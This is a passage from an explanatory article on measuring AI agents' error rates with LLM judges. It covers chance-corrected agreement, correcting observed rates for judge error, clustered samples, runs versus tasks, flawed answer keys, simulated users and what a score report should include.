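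Raw agreement can also look high by chance. Suppose a judge and a person each flag 10% of an agent's messages. If both flagged messages at random, they would still agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If the judge and the person each flag 10% of the messages, they would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each flagged half the messages, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% would give a kappa of 0.80.

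Bogdanov and colleagues report a kappa of 0.83 for 200 texts in which agents explained why they were about to eat the marshmallow. The kappa measures agreement on the labels for those reasons, such as impulse or fatigue. It doesn't apply to the survival curves, because a program recorded when each agent ate.

Among newer studies, judges do best on narrow questions about results. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge and human annotators agreed on 95.7% of the individual criteria in 100 phone-agent trajectories, with a kappa of 0.89. Judging a whole trajectory for hallucinations is harder. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), the judge and the annotators agreed on 176 of 224 trajectories (78.6%), including 141 that both flagged. These counts imply a kappa of only 0.45 to 0.48. They agreed on the exact types of hallucination in 82 of the 141. The judge often missed logical errors, which can be detected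 only by comparing several steps.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), a study of agents that explain the inner workings of language models, found a similar split. Kappa was 0.86 for the accuracy of the agents' final output and 0.48 for the soundness of their plans to validate it. People also agreed less with one another about the plans than about the output. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found in November that current models are still limited in their ability to find where an error began, as Liu and colleagues had found with older models.

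The rules for counting agreement also matter. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 for a judge of agents' subgoals, but it counted every case that people found ambiguous as agreement with the judge.

Two judges with similar accuracy can err in opposite directions. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six judging methods with five models on 931 phone-agent trajectories. The judges were 76.4% to 90.9% accurate at deciding whether the agent had succeeded. Pairs of human annotators agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences. On the hardest cases, one judge model mostly rejected successful runs and another mostly accepted failed ones. *iOSWorld* (2026) also found one judge that erred in the opposite direction from all the others. Switching judges can therefore raise or lower an agent's score even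 if the new judge is just as accurate.

A good judge is also of little use if nothing acts on its verdicts. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's agent for taking food and drink orders. The automatic check passed all 100 test conversations, but human review confirmed 23 defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge did note a suspected bug in 125. But its scoring form had only three categories, so it filed 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts under "brand voice". The automatic check did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

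Human annotators also miss defects. Two annotators labelled 80 of the company's conversations and agreed on 72. In seven of the eight disagreements, one of them had missed a real defect.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge flags 90% of hallucinated claims (its sensitivity) and clears 85% of sound ones (its specificity). It reads 1,000 claims, of which 200 are hallucinated. It flags 180 of those and also 120 of the 800 sound claims. The observed rate is therefore 30%, although the true rate is 20%. In general,

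observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15/0.75, or 20%. The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges.

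The size and direction of the error depend on the true rate. The same judge would report about 19% when the true rate is 5% and about 16% when it is 1%, so a fivefold improvement would look minor. It would underestimate a true rate of 80%, reporting 75%.

A judge's wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances can also partly cancel out. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' memory, the judge was given the correct answers and graded 92.67% of 300 responses correctly. The published precision and recall imply that it rejected 15 correct responses and accepted 7 incorrect ones. These 22 mistakes lowered the agent's score only from 68.3% to 65.7%.

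The correction requires both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, so an overall agreement figure isn't enough. If a judge is wrong about 12% of claims and reports a rate of 30%, the true rate could be anywhere from 18% (if all its mistakes are false alarms) to 42% (if they are all misses).

The correction can fail even when both of the judge's error rates are known. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, so if J is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected one. If the observed rate is lower than the judge's assumed false-alarm rate, the result is negative. Zhang, Wang and Lei point out that an observed rate of zero can't be corrected, because there is no signal to scale up. Their automatic check reported zero defects, so the formula would have returned zero or less.

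The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates with every agent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with answers to biology questions. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, one comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

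For example, suppose two versions of the flight agent both make up 20% of their claims. The judge has the error rates above for version A. For version B they are the same, except that it accepts 95% of sound claims, perhaps because B writes more plainly. The judge then flags 30% of A's claims and 22% of B's. Correcting both figures with A's error rates gives 20% for A and about 9% for B, so B appears to make up claims less than half as often as A, even though their true rates are equal. An evaluator who compares agents should have people check a sample of claims from each.

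### Why 1,500 claims can count as 395

A rate from a sample also has sampling error. For n independent claims and a rate p,

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

About 95% of samples give a rate within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. With a rate of 30% and 1,500 claims, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 28% to 32%.

Claims from one conversation aren't independent, though. When each conversation supplies m claims, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of claims is

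effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

In *HALLUHARD*, a full set of 1,500 claims comes from 100 conversations, with 15 from each. If the correlation between claims in the same conversation were 0.2, the 1,500 claims would carry as much information as 1,500 / (1 + 14 × 0.2) ≈ 395 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 25% to 35%. The 0.2 is an assumption, and an evaluator would have to estimate the real value from the data.

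Under that assumption, checking ten more claims in each of the 100 conversations would raise the effective number only from 395 to 431. Checking 1,000 claims in new conversations instead, at 15 per conversation, would raise it to about 658.

Evaluators can use a bootstrap to avoid estimating the correlation. They randomly draw whole conversations with replacement, recalculate the rate, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Wang, Gu and colleagues resampled whole tasks because up to four agents had attempted each one. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resampled whole papers and also varied the judge's error rates, which it had estimated from only 164 hand-checked pairs of review comments.

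Uncertainty about the judge can matter more than the number of claims. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine the two sources of error. For a hallucination rate, their formula is

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate, θ the corrected rate, s the judge's sensitivity and c its specificity. To check the judge, people labelled m₀ claims as sound and m₁ as hallucinated.

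In the example with an observed rate of 30%, an effective n of 395, and 100 human-labelled claims of each kind, the corrected rate is 20%, with an interval of about 10% to 30%. More than half of the variance comes from estimating specificity on only 100 sound claims. Most claims are sound, so a small error in specificity changes the corrected rate a lot. Labelling 400 sound claims instead would narrow the interval to about 13% to 27%. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample first and using it to decide how many claims of each kind to label.

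### More runs or more tasks?

Repeated runs have a similar problem, since 20 runs of one task are not 20 different tasks. Milletarì and Kundu separate the variation between tasks from the variation between runs of the same task. For M tasks with N runs each,

variance of the average success rate = B/M + W/(M × N)

B is the variance of the true success rates across tasks. W is the average of p(1 − p), where p is now a task's true success rate. More runs per task shrink only the part that comes from W, while more tasks shrink both parts.

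In a simulated example, an agent attempts 20 tasks 20 times each and succeeds in 48% of the runs. Treating the 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points. Grouping the runs by task gives a standard error of 7.3 points and a 95% interval from about 34% to 63%. The larger figure applies when estimating how the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind. If only these 20 tasks matter, the standard error is 2.0 points.

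This example assumes that the true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under that assumption, dividing the 400 runs among 100 tasks, with four runs each, would roughly halve the expected standard error, from 6.8 to 3.5 points. Five runs on each of 26 tasks, the number of airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used, would give a margin of error of about 13 points either way. One run per task would give the most precise average for a fixed number of runs, but the evaluator couldn't measure consistency.

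Using very few runs can also make the result for a single task look more certain than it is. If an agent fails all five runs, the usual estimate of the standard error is zero, but an agent with a 45% chance of success on each run would still fail all five about 5% of the time.

The same runs can support a conclusion about one metric but not another. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after extra training on business tasks. Its success rate on single attempts improved, but the 95% intervals for the changes in pass@5 and pass@20 included zero.

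### Errors in the test itself

Confidence intervals don't account for errors in the answer key. Cuadron and colleagues found in 2025 that 24 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench* had faults, such as incorrect solutions or ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy was considerably higher on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set, so older success rates on the full set are probably too low.

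Among their reliability scores, predictability and safety improved for almost every agent, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. The biggest gain was in calibration, which measures whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. Suppose an agent is 95% confident on each of ten tasks and gets them all right, but the answer key is wrong for four. Its measured success rate is 60%, so it appears overconfident by 35 points when it was actually underconfident by 5.

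A wrong answer key affects consistency differently because it can produce the same result on every run. If an agent solves a task correctly on all five runs but is marked wrong each time, its outcome consistency on that task is perfect. Removing the task corrects the agent's success rate but may leave its consistency score unchanged or lower it.

### Simulated users and frozen situations

A simulated user can make a good agent fail by leaving out the 6 p.m. limit, or help a weak one by giving details that a real customer would forget. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images, therefore uses a separate LLM to judge the simulated user. Human annotators also checked 100 trajectories to see whether the user made the scripted corrections and changes of goal, sent the right images and sounded natural. The standard was lenient, since a user still passed if it was slightly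 unnatural or ended the conversation early over a perceived mistake by the agent.

A simulated user that follows its script may still not behave like a real customer. To test this, an evaluator would have to compare simulated conversations with real ones. The scores also depend on the mix of requests. Zhang, Wang and Lei deliberately included many conversations with cancellations and complicated dietary needs, so they expect ordinary traffic to have fewer defects that span several turns.

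Mistakes by the simulated user affect pass^k especially strongly. Suppose an agent would succeed in 90% of runs with a perfect user, but the user spoils 5% of runs at random. The success rate falls to 85.5%, and the chance of succeeding eight times in a row falls from 43% to 29%. Evaluators should report how many runs the user spoiled and ideally repeat part of the test with a different model simulating the user.

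Snapshots need no simulated user, but they don't measure how often each agent reaches the situations they test. In a hypothetical comparison, agent A hallucinates after 20% of failed clicks and agent B after 30%, so A looks better on snapshots. But if A has ten failed clicks per 1,000 steps and B has two, failed clicks lead to 2 hallucinated actions per 1,000 steps for A and 0.6 for B.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are static and recommend live runs for future ones. The two methods work well together, since live runs can show how often each situation arises and snapshots can then test it many times. Snapshots also need the correction for related samples, because variants that differ only in one inserted question give less information than the same number of separate situations.

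### What to report with a score

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. It also warns that a count of incidents can't be converted to a rate without a record of how much the system was used. A report on the flight agent that others could compare with their own might contain the following invented details.

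| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | One checkable claim in a message to the customer |
| Denominator | 1,500 claims that the judge could check, with 80 uncheckable ones left out |
| Turns | Three per conversation, with five claims drawn from each reply |
| Runs | 100 different tasks, one run each, with no runs dropped |
| Scaffold | Names and versions of the model, tools, instructions and simulated user |
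| Judge | Model and instructions, with 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity on 200 claims labelled by people |
| Uncertainty | Observed rate 30%, corrected rate 20%, 95% interval 10% to 30%, allowing for related claims and judge error |

Without the last two rows, a reader could easily choose the wrong agent. If a competitor reports an uncorrected rate of 25% from the same judge, its agent looks worse than one with a corrected rate of 20%. But if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes with both agents, the competitor's corrected rate is about 13%.

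The figures also apply only to the system the evaluator tested. If the airline changes the model, the instructions or a tool, Pan and colleagues recommend documenting the change and retesting the parts it affects.
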